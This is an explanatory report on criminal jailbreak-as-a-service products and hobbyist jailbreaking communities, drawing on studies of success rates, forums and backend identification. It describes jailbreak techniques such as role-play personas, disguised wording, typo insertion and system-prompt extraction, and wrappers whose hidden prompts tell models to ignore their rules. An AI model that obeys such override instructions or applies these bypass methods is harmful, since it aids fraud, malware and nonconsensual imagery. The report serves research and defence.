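# Criminal jailbreak services compared with hobbyist jailbreaking

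## What is a jailbreak, and who shares or sells them?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chatbot to answer a request despite its guardrails, the measures meant to make it refuse harmful requests. People began writing jailbreaks within a day of OpenAI releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Many still do it for amusement or reputation and post the results where anyone can copy them. Other people sell criminals access to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Hobbyists and sellers use many of the same techniques, because many of the paid services are another company's chatbot, jailbroken and renamed.

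### Guardrails and the ways around them

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text which words are likely to follow others, and uses those patterns to write. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are all language models that people use through a chat window. Their training text includes material on malware and fraud, so without further work a model will write a scam email as readily as a legitimate one. Developers therefore add guardrails. They train the model further, using human judgements of its answers, until it declines certain requests. They also filter what users type and what the model writes back, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and close the offending ones. Usage varies, and Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, calls the training "alignment" and uses "guardrails" only for the checks that run during a conversation.

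In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) define jailbreak prompts as prompts designed to bypass those safeguards and draw out content that breaks the developer's usage policy. Some tell the model to play a character who has no rules. Others disguise the forbidden words, present the request as scholarship, or approach the subject gradually. A jailbreak removes an obstacle to something the model could already write, so the quality of the answer still depends on the model.

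A model receives a system prompt before the user's first message. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. A bank might use one to keep its help desk bot on the subject of banking. Because the system prompt accompanies every later question, it is a convenient place to keep a jailbreak.

A program can send messages to a commercial model if it has an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. A seller with a key can build a wrapper, a simple program that adds a hidden system prompt to the customer's message, sends both to the backend model (the model that produces the answers), and returns the reply under the seller's own brand. Many legitimate businesses also run wrappers, but a criminal wrapper's hidden prompt contains different instructions.

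Some developers also publish their models' files for anyone to download and run. People can use these open-weight models without going through a company, so there is no account to close. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that xAI could in theory spot a criminal system prompt on Grok and revoke the API key behind it, whereas anyone can host Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on their own server. An uncensored model, usually an open-weight one, was either trained without refusals or had them removed later. Cisco Talos ran one on an ordinary local machine with free software and got a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over passwords or money) without a jailbreak. The drawback is that larger models, which write better answers, need more hardware.

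### Hobbyists, sellers and the cases between

Hobbyist jailbreakers make or share jailbreaks for interest, status or unrestricted use, and the jailbreaks are free pieces of text. In the first week after ChatGPT's release, the software developer Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, described getting round its refusals as a game in which the player coaxes the chatbot into suggesting crimes. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreaks from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which shared a jailbreak only once.

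Sellers give customers a login or a chat bot instead of a text to copy. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 25 that advertised criminal AI services, meaning paid tools that run on a language model and are marketed for crime. The listings covered 14 separate services, at prices from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. Customers are partly paying for distance from the developer, since Trend Micro, a security firm, reports that criminals generally avoid using ChatGPT directly for fear of being traced. A service that sells jailbroken access to another company's model is known in the trade as jailbreak-as-a-service.

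Money is the obvious motive, though not every seller admits it. WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the reporter Brian Krebs that he did not do it for money. Krebs on Security (2023) also reports that licences cost between 500 and 5,000 euros and that about 200 customers had paid.

Many chatbots fall between the two groups. Besides the 14 paid services, Lin and colleagues found 198 free bots on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where anyone can publish a customised chatbot. They counted a bot if it gave usable malicious output in at least one of three tries at a test prompt. On FlowGPT, these bots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary bots. Nobody knows how many of the users intended to commit a crime. The study calls both the paid services and the free bots "Malla", so its often-repeated total of 212 malicious services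 includes only 14 paid ones.

Other cases are harder to classify as criminal or hobbyist. KawaiiGPT is a free or nearly free chatbot that its makers promote in underground spaces. WhiteRabbitNeo is an uncensored model that its makers present as a tool for security teams, but Cisco Talos calls it popular with criminals. Paid role-play sites charge for uncensored chat, but their customers mostly want erotic or violent fiction. WormGPT's sellers changed how they described their product. They launched it with a promise of "all sorts of illegal stuff", but within weeks of the first press coverage they were insisting in their sales channel, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" Marketing is a usable test for what counts as a criminal service, but a seller can quickly change the marketing without changing the product.

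### From shared prompts to resold accounts

*Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), a post in the AI Incident Database, reported that people broke ChatGPT's safety features in less than a day. The best-known early jailbreak, a persona called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), dates from December 2022, according to a news story on Newsio (2023).

Paid offers followed in the spring. The earliest listing that Lin and colleagues found was posted on 12 April 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with a market for hacking tools. It advertised CodeGPT, a set of jailbreak prompts priced at ten of the forum's own tokens. WormGPT, which ran on a free open-weight model, came out that June. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) dates its closure to 8 August 2023, the day Krebs named its creator. Imitators were already appearing by then, and the number of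 listings rose from two to twelve during July and August.

By 2024 hardly anyone was still trying to build a criminal model. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reports that Trend Micro counted only one, WormGPT, and a growing number of jailbreaking services. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote in *Back to the Hype* that criminals seemed to have given up training models and were jailbreaking existing ones instead. After the original WormGPT ended, two new versions with the same name appeared on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, gained access to both and traced one to Mixtral and the other to Grok.

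The 2026 market is more mixed. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes wrappers and chat bots sold beside stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys, which let a criminal use a mainstream model at someone else's expense. It also describes tools closer to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out steps of a task as well as write about it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking actor built a commercial tool that uses jailbroken Claude models to probe and attack computer systems.

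Sellers also kept launching plain chatbots, some of them cheap. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT для плохих парней*, reports that a new one, MessiahGPT, costs eight dollars a month. Another, Kriminal, sells subscriptions to criminals on the open web, and *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, by Todd, reports that the security firm ThreatDown found it runs on jailbroken Grok. Luciferus appeared in September. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes it as a subscription for people who don't want to bother with jailbreaks. On 1 December the Russian business daily Vedomosti, in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), reported that dark-web sellers were passing off ordinary models as special hacking AI. Experts told the paper that buyers were overpaying for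 standard, safe products.

### Uplift

Whether any of this matters depends on what a criminal could do without it. The usual word is uplift, which for a given person and a given crime is

uplift = chance of success with the tool − chance of success with the best alternative

In an invented example, a novice trying to break into a small firm's email succeeds 10% of the time with ready-made scripts (attack programs written and shared by other people), 12% with help from an ordinary chatbot, and 13% with a paid criminal chatbot. The paid tool's uplift is one percentage point, because the novice already has the ordinary chatbot, though a seller could fairly advertise a three-point improvement over the scripts.

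Most of the argument is about what buyers could do without the service. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, point out that cybercrime already relies heavily on ready-made scripts, and that beginners find AI coding tools of little use by comparison. Skilled attackers can do the work themselves. In ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, the security specialist Woollven describes the output as "stuff a decent hacker could pull off without an AI assistant". Free jailbreaks are another alternative, so a paid service adds less as hobbyists' work improves. WormGPT's creator told Krebs that his product was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak.

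The definition measures only the chance that one attempt succeeds, while Rapid7 argues that AI mainly affects speed and scale. A per-attempt figure misses the benefit to a fraudster who can now send emails in ten languages, even if the emails are no more convincing than before. An increase of one percentage point can also matter if enough people buy the tool, since it adds ten successes per 1,000 attempts.

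### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has measured uplift of this kind directly in working criminals. What exists is evidence of four kinds, each with its own gaps.

Buying and testing a service is the best way for researchers to learn what it is, but sellers can choose whom they sell to. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of their 14 services. One seller grew suspicious at their questions and refused the sale, and three others took payment and sent nothing. Cisco Talos had a similar experience with FraudGPT, whose seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. The services that researchers manage to test are therefore a skewed sample. They exclude the frauds, which makes the market look better than it is, and perhaps also the most careful operators. Test results also become outdated. By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked, partly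 because OpenAI had retired the older models that three of them depended on. Buying a service also doesn't show what its paying customers do with it.

Criminal forums provide more direct evidence about the customers. Hughes and colleagues picked out 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in an archive of more than 100 million posts, and later extended the sample to July 2026. They found far more talk about getting hold of criminal chatbots than about using them successfully. They acknowledge that people who have found something that works may prefer to keep it to themselves, but argue that forums reward anyone who can demonstrate a working method, so real gains ought to leave traces. That argument seems right for open forums but weaker for private groups, and the study excludes organised crime and state hackers.

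Casework on real incidents starts with the damage and any files, emails and logs the attacker left behind. It can link a tool to a victim, which the other methods rarely do. But investigators usually can't tell which model wrote a well-written phishing email, or whether a model wrote it at all, and they can't investigate attacks that nobody notices. Published cases also tend to be the striking ones, and Hughes and colleagues warn that some may describe experiments that never led to harm at scale.

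Developers' logs record what people typed, including requests the model refused, but only on the developer's own platform. A wrapper with hundreds of customers can look like a single account, and developers receive no data from an open-weight model run on a private server. The logs also don't show whether an email written with the model fooled anyone. Outsiders can seldom check the findings, because the companies generally publish reports but not the underlying data.

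Much of the published testing and casework comes from security firms, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues see a clear incentive for these firms to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Simonovich's post on the two WormGPT versions ends with a list of Cato products to buy, but it is still useful evidence because he used both bots and extracted their hidden instructions. The coverage of MessiahGPT is thinner. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, relays the security firm Trellix's account of how the seller markets the service. That account is evidence of how the service is advertised, but offers little evidence of whether the ransomware would run.

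## Who are the hobbyist jailbreakers, and what do they produce?

Most hobbyist jailbreakers write or copy a prompt, see whether it works, and post it for others to try. A much smaller number keep at it for months, collect other people's prompts, and build a reputation under their real name or a pseudonym. Most of the research on them covers ChatGPT's first year.

### Motives and ideas of harm

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked at Microsoft or Google. Most were men, partly because only four of the twelve people approached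 who weren't men agreed to talk.

Most interviewees jailbroke models for fun, in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one answered. They played games such as getting the model to suggest cannibalism, explain how to raise the dead or give a recipe for methamphetamine, and one challenged friends and family to play too. An attempt usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Attention was part of the reward, and one person reached about 100,000 people with a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

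Others had more practical reasons. A few already tested models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have his models under control and that a clever opponent could break them immediately.

The interviewees said they had no interest in hurting anyone or breaking the law, and several doubted that a rude or offensive answer was harmful in itself. One saw nothing wrong with getting a private chatbot to be rude if nobody else would read it, but objected to tricking a social media bot into insulting strangers. The same man had been shown a website that generated illustrated children's stories and was open to attack. He didn't attack it himself, but he explained the method to the person who had shown him the site. That person used it, and the site began producing pictures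 of people having their heads cut off.

Sharing jailbreaks was normal, and only one interviewee remembered any criticism for it. People cared more about credit. A blogger who had compiled well-known examples wanted to make clear that most were other people's work.

These interviews are good evidence about the open community, but weaker evidence about hobbyists in general. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. They also called the activity "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and defined it as non-malicious, so the study would exclude anyone who used the same prompts for fraud. The last interviews took place about three months before the earliest paid listing that Lin and colleagues found, so they can't show whether any of the 28 later sold jailbreaks.

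### From discovery to replacement

Hobbyists use role-play, gradual escalation and disguised wording. They also claim special authority, for example by saying that the conversation is exempt from the normal rules. Many prompts combine several of these techniques.

Finding a combination that works is mostly trial and error. Some interviewees compared it to alchemy or casting spells, because they couldn't predict what a given phrase would do. It also doesn't take much expertise. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. People with no special training managed it, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

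Hobbyists then post the prompt for other people to try. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under these posts were often about whether the prompt worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the website JailbreakChat published submitted prompts after a brief check and ranked them by logged-in users' up and down votes. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could fall in the ranking.

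Far more people read these posts than write them. When Shen and colleagues studied r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit jailbreaking forum, it had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks they collected there came from only 183 accounts. Across all their sources, 28 accounts had each refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest, a Discord user, posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

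A jailbreak typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. The earliest copy of DAN in the collection was posted on 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, and variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord a month later. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks were on websites, mainly FlowGPT. One group of related prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Discord users had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

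Hobbyists had reason to be cautious about posting jailbreaks publicly, since developers could read the posts. Inie and colleagues report that the best-known collections quickly became a resource for the companies whose models were targeted. The companies kept updating those models, so a prompt that worked one day could fail the next. Hobbyists then reworded the prompt or looked for something new.

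### How long shared jailbreaks lasted, and how often they worked

To measure how long prompts circulated, Shen and colleagues sorted their 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. They call these families "communities", although the members are prompts rather than people. About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. These small families circulated for an average of 42 days and were shared by an average of two accounts. The larger families averaged 208 days and 24 accounts.

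The researchers suggest that the larger families spread because they worked better, but their tests only weakly support this. On GPT-3.5, a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for prompts from the 11 largest. Obscure jailbreaks were harder to find but often nearly as effective as famous ones.

For the main test, the researchers used GPT-4 to help write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and tried every question with every prompt five times, for a total of 107,250 trials. A trial counted as a success if the model answered the question, even incorrectly, instead of refusing or speaking in generalities. Success is therefore weak evidence that any malware would run. The results below are for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

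| Subject of the question | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | 99.3% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The effect varied widely by topic, which the bottom row doesn't show. GPT-3.5 already answered most questions about lobbying without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak made it slightly less helpful on them. It refused nearly all questions about fraud, but with a free prompt from the internet it answered about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 was no more resistant overall. Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both models, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

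OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was barely better at resisting jailbreaks, but with the version released on 6 November, the average success rate of prompts from the large families fell from 67% to 10%, and 39 of the 55 now worked less than a tenth of the time. The new version refused to add one and one when the question came with one of these failed jailbreaks, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question.

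If there was a patch, it was easy to get around. Adding random typing errors to 10% of its words raised the most effective prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Rewording a prompt by machine also helped, usually within ten attempts. Three prompts from the small families, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time without changes. In 2023, a shared jailbreak could therefore keep working for months, and after a patch its users could often reword it instead of inventing a new one.

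These rates are not a reliable guide to current models, which have different training and filters. No comparable survey of public jailbreaks appears to exist for 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how long a shared prompt now lasts or how often it works.

### Pliny the Liberator and organised groups

Since 2023 the most prominent hobbyist has been a person known as Pliny the Liberator. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* describes jailbreaks of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The one for OpenAI's GPT-4o was a reusable template with a slot for the user's question. The results ranged from explicit song lyrics and an attempt to diagnose an X-ray to instructions for making methamphetamine and pictures of pop stars taking drugs. Much of this output seems meant to prove that the guardrails are gone, whether or not anyone needs the answer.

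In May 2023 Pliny also started a Discord community, BASI PROMPT1NG, so that jailbreakers could pool their methods. In December 2025 Pliny and a fellow jailbreaker, John V, talked to the podcast Latent Space about that community, a smaller hacker collective called BT6, and Libertas, Pliny's public collection of prompts. They also discussed universal jailbreaks, which are single prompts meant to unlock a model for any subject, and a public challenge in which Anthropic invited people to attack its defences.

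The interview adds a motive that was less visible among the people Inie and colleagues met. It opens with the philosophy of "AI liberation" and later contrasts "security theater" with real safety. For someone who thinks the restrictions are mostly for show, publishing a way around them is an argument as well as a game. It also brings an audience, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive matters more.

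In the first months after ChatGPT's release, people were publishing failures of each big company's new model within hours of its launch, according to Inie and colleagues. There is no good evidence on how quickly people jailbreak the models of 2026. A screenshot or a posted prompt can show that an attack worked at least once, but not how often it fails, how many attempts came before it, or whether it still works a week later.

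### What people want from a jailbroken model

Jailbreaking has spread well beyond this small public scene. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed about 900 chatbot users on whether they had ever tried it, and why. Of these, 129 said they did it to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 for entertainment, and 120 to get information the chatbot refused to give, which is between 13% and 14% for each motive. Men were more than twice as likely as women to report jailbreaking for entertainment, and the newest and longest-standing users did it more than the rest.

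These answers fit the earlier interviews, with curiosity and fun as common as any practical purpose. They don't show how many people wanted help with a crime, because "information the chatbot refused to give" could mean a bomb recipe, medical advice or a plot for a violent novel. People planning a crime also have a reason not to say so in a survey.

Sex is a recurring theme in hobbyist jailbreaking. In Vice's *I Coaxed ChatGPT Into a Deeply Unsettling BDSM Relationship* (2023), a reporter describes talking the chatbot into sexual role-play. Some of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected on FlowGPT were evidently written for the same purpose. When the researchers used one of them to request political campaign emails, the model refused, replying, "My sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns."

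Fiction of this kind involves only the user, but image models can alter photographs of real people. The Star (2025) reports on an investigation by the magazine WIRED into a Reddit forum where people exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini change the clothes in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for her to be shown in a bikini, and another user replied with a fake image of her in one. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* cites a report by the news site 404 Media on similar activity involving xAI's model. It also quotes WIRED on a cache of about 1,200 links to images and videos made with Grok, including very explicit sexual videos, though it is unclear from the passage how many of the images and videos required a jailbreak.

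Nobody in the Reddit exchange was selling anything, so they still count as hobbyists in the sense used here. But the woman in the photograph was still affected, and this was clearly harmful by the test that Inie's interviewee applied to chatbots. The early picture of jailbreakers as harmless tinkerers does not fit everyone who now uses their methods.

### Platforms begin to close the forums

By December 2025 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had grown to more than 229,000 members, about 17 times its size in the 2023 study. That month Reddit banned it without warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which covers interference with the site's normal operation. This puzzled users, and some guessed that the ban was related to Reddit's data deals with AI companies. A few days later The Star reported what appears to be the same ban, but there Reddit's spokesperson stressed a different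 rule, against sexual images of people who haven't consented. If both reports concern the same forum, the bikini pictures are a more likely cause than the data deals, but Reddit's reasoning remains unclear.

X moved against jailbreaking at about the same time. Pliny noticed that X's new terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaks meant to override safety controls, and that users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb adds that GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had been removing collections of prompts. It says the three companies' actions look like a coordinated effort, but offers no evidence that they consulted one another.

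Some of the displaced Reddit users went to Discord, and others began moving their prompts to decentralised platforms that no single company controls. Nobody has a good count of how many moved, how many gave up, or what they have released since. Discord is harder to study because outsiders need an invitation to each server. Shen and colleagues got into six servers in 2023, all found through a public directory.

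## What is inside a criminal AI service?

Most of the criminal AI services that researchers have managed to take apart are wrappers, with no model of their own.

### One message through a wrapper

Kriminal is a useful example because its website's code lists its suppliers. Suppose a customer who has logged in and bought credit with cryptocurrency asks it for an email that impersonates a bank's fraud department. A program that the seller controls adds a hidden system prompt to the request. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, Kriminal adds the same instructions to every request. They give the model its Kriminal persona and tell it to disregard any rule that would limit its answer.

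The program then sends everything to xAI, the company behind Grok. Chat models generally keep no memory between requests, so a wrapper has to resend the earlier conversation each time. Grok writes a reply or a refusal, xAI bills the account, and the customer sees the text under Kriminal's name. Kriminal charges ten cents for the message. A Telegram bot works much the same way, except that Telegram carries the messages and the seller needs no website.

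Each supplier sees only part of the operation. ThreatDown points out that the company carrying the site's traffic doesn't know what the traffic is for, and that the payment company doesn't know what the customer bought. ThreatDown concludes that no single supplier can act on the whole operation. But xAI sees much more than the others because it receives both the hidden instructions and the customer's question as readable text, though not the customer's name.

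### The main designs

In 2024, Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro sorted the services they had seen into three groups. The first group, criminal models trained on malicious data, seemed to include only WormGPT. The second, jailbreak-as-a-service, offered an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, a promise of privacy, and a jailbreak that the seller kept up to date. The rest looked like scams or failed projects, because their sellers listed impressive features without demonstrating any.

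The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly advertised working jailbreaks of models such as GPT-4. BlackhatGPT's seller instead presented it as a new criminal model and made videos of it writing malicious code. One video showed a web address, where the researchers found a chat page that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API.

This typology separates real products from empty advertisements well, but it mixes how a service works with whether the seller is honest. It also has no category for sellers who run somebody else's uncensored model, or for the agent platforms that came later. Sorting services only by how they are built gives four designs.

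| Design | What produces the answers | What the seller adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken commercial model | A company's model on that company's computers | A hidden prompt, a chat page or bot, and billing | Kriminal |
| Hosted uncensored model | A model without refusals on computers the seller owns or rents | The computers, a chat page or bot, and billing | FreedomGPT |
| Retrained model | An existing model after more training on criminal material | The training data and the extra training | The first WormGPT, by reputation |
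| Agent platform | One or more models connected to other programs | Scanners, web search or a place to run code | Trim's AI Pentest Checker |

An agent platform can use any of the other three designs for its model. Some of the cheapest products don't include a wrapper. Lin and colleagues found that MakerGPT, like CodeGPT, was just a set of jailbreak prompts.

A seller who hosts a model has no supplier account to lose, but has to provide the hardware. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that many criminals turned to jailbreaks partly because they had limited computing resources and because scams were common among sellers of criminal models. Hosting may be getting easier. In March 2026 Trim, a Russian-speaking seller, told forum readers they could rent a server for about $3 an hour that was big enough to run GLM-5, a large model, with its refusals removed.

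Criminal services have many uncensored models to choose from if they want to host one. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, whose publishers had labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Researchers, hobbyists and people who want erotic fiction also download these models, so the total is a poor measure of criminal demand.

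Sellers have nevertheless mostly chosen commercial models. Lin and colleagues identified a backend model for seven of the nine services they obtained, and all but FreedomGPT used one of OpenAI's. Of the 198 free bots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5. Barcelona reports in *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise* that by July 2024 Trend Micro believed many of the new chatbots on Telegram were also jailbreak services, even when their sellers didn't mention it.

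Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that jailbreak-as-a-service was still the dominant design at the end of 2025, and it found no homegrown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. KawaiiGPT was a wrapper around several models, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. DevilGPT was mostly a collection of other AI tools. A seller who uses several suppliers can switch between them without telling customers, so a test can only identify the backend model in use at the time.

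### How researchers identify the backend model

Sellers sometimes supply a service's source code. Lin and colleagues obtained the code for WolfGPT and Evil-GPT and could read which OpenAI models the programs used. Neither program contained a jailbreak. They sent customers' requests to two older models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which answered without one. The study calls these models "uncensored", although they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI later retired them.

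For services with their own websites, the researchers recorded the traffic between the browser and the server. EscapeGPT's traffic included the names of a GPT-3.5 model and a jailbreak in separate fields. XXXGPT's model was easier to identify because the seller hosted the service on Poe, where the page listed the model.

DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT ran on servers that hid the final step, so the researchers compared writing styles instead. They asked six candidate models 20 questions about malicious code, repeating each question six times at each of 21 temperature settings (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary). Six requests failed, leaving 15,114 answers. The researchers used software to turn each answer's text and code into lists of numbers, and trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to identify which model had written each answer.

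In tests on answers the classifier had not seen, precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87% of its attributions to a model were correct and it identified about 87% of each model's answers. It matched DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a freely available model.

The 0.87 makes these results look more certain than they are. The classifier had to choose one of the six candidates, so it would have given a wrong name to a service that used a seventh. A service's hidden prompt can also change how its answers look, which would make them harder to sort than answers from the models themselves. The better reason to believe the results is that they agree with other clues. DarkGPT's chat page named Davinci-003, EscapeGPT's traffic named GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT's public files linked to the Luna model. (The study's own summary table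 lists EscapeGPT as uncensored, which doesn't fit either the traffic or the classifier.)

Researchers can also ask the chatbot which model it is. The answer is weak evidence on its own, because the system prompt can tell a model to give a false name, and models sometimes get their own names wrong. Getting a chatbot to repeat its system prompt is more reliable. Lin and colleagues tried this on 143 free bots whose prompts were already public, and it worked 93% of the time. The recovered prompts scored 0.88 and 0.83 on two measures of similarity to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The method then recovered 52 prompts behind 54 of the 55 bots whose prompts were hidden. The success rate may be lower for paid services, because a seller with paying customers has more reason to block such requests or plant a false prompt.

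Only the company that runs a model can confirm from its own records whether a criminal service is using it, and companies rarely comment on individual services. xAI and Mistral did not reply when CyberScoop asked them about the two WormGPT variants that Simonovich had examined, according to its article *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

### The two later WormGPTs

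Simonovich got access to both bots through Telegram for his June 2025 report. He asked each one to identify itself, then to write a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer, and both did. He then used jailbreaks on the bots to find out what they were running on.

The version sold by a user called keanu answered that it was powered by Grok. A few days later, Simonovich extracted its system prompt, which instructed Grok to play a character and bypass its own guardrails. After a few more days he got a different prompt, in which the seller had tried to add instructions against revealing it. Simonovich concluded that the bot was a wrapper around Grok's API. That seems likely, but most of the published evidence comes from the bot's own answers, and he reports no network traffic or source code to confirm it independently.

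The version from a seller called xzin0vich gave clearer evidence of the model behind it. Its system prompt told it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model" and to always stay in WormGPT mode. The instruction would be strange for any other model, although Simonovich considered whether it was left over from an earlier version or meant to mislead. The bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral, such as using two "experts" (specialised parts of the model) for each piece of text. These details are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can't inspect its own structure while answering. It may have learned them from public documentation or guessed correctly.

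Simonovich was highly confident that the bot ran on Mixtral. He also thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal data, but he described no test for that, and the hidden prompt would be enough to explain the bot's behaviour.

### Kriminal's code and its denials

Code on Kriminal's public website suggests that the service relies on other companies' models, although its seller described it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where that supplier's customers top up credit. The list described Grok as the main engine for "all chat and agent runs". It also named OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, as the source of Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, and Tavily as the source of web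 search results.

ThreatDown then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name the underlying model. It answered that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It also revealed its system prompt and named Tavily when asked about search. ThreatDown warns that a seller can program a chatbot to say anything, so it treats these answers only as suggestive. Todd calls the Grok finding the strongest in the investigation because the chatbot's answers match the code.

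The chatbot's answer and the code match on the company but not the version, since the code lists only Grok 3 models by name. The seller may have upgraded without changing the list, or the chatbot may have misstated its version. Either way, the code is better evidence, because a seller has little reason to fake a list of suppliers that contradicts the sales pitch.

The evidence about Anthropic's Claude is much weaker. Kriminal's code lists Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but Claude isn't among the suppliers with billing links, and the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it. According to Todd, the chatbot's answers didn't confirm that Kriminal uses Claude either. Kriminal might buy access through a reseller or sell another model under Claude's name. ThreatDown notes this gap in its breakdown of the site, but later in the same article it states without qualification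 that Claude handles long documents.

### How much is known about retraining

Sellers often advertise their models as trained on malware or dark-web data. Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, so if the claim is true, the seller has probably fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove refusals or teach a style of writing. With enough good material, it might also make a model better at particular crimes, as the sellers imply.

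The first WormGPT is the usual example. Its creator reportedly began work in February 2023 and announced it on Hack Forums that March, three months before its release. It was built on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. GPT-J has six billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was small even by 2023 standards. It had not been given the additional training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. WormGPT's phishing emails are therefore not evidence of criminal training, because unmodified GPT-J would not have refused to write them either.

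Very little else is certain. Ciancaglini and Sancho put WormGPT in a group of its own, but they wrote only that it "looked like" a model trained on malicious data. Lin and colleagues call it fine-tuned in their discussion of prices, but they never got access to it, and their summary table leaves its design blank. They also call FreedomGPT fine-tuned in that passage, although their own tests traced it to a model that someone else had made and published. No outside researcher appears to have examined WormGPT's files or training data. Its creator told Krebs that it was no different from any other uncensored AI, which makes special training seem less likely, or at least less important.

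Other claims have even less evidence behind them. FraudGPT's advertisement gave the size of its training dataset, but Ciancaglini and Sancho thought the service might be a scam. DarkBERT was supposedly trained on text from the dark web, but Lin and colleagues could not buy it to check the claim.

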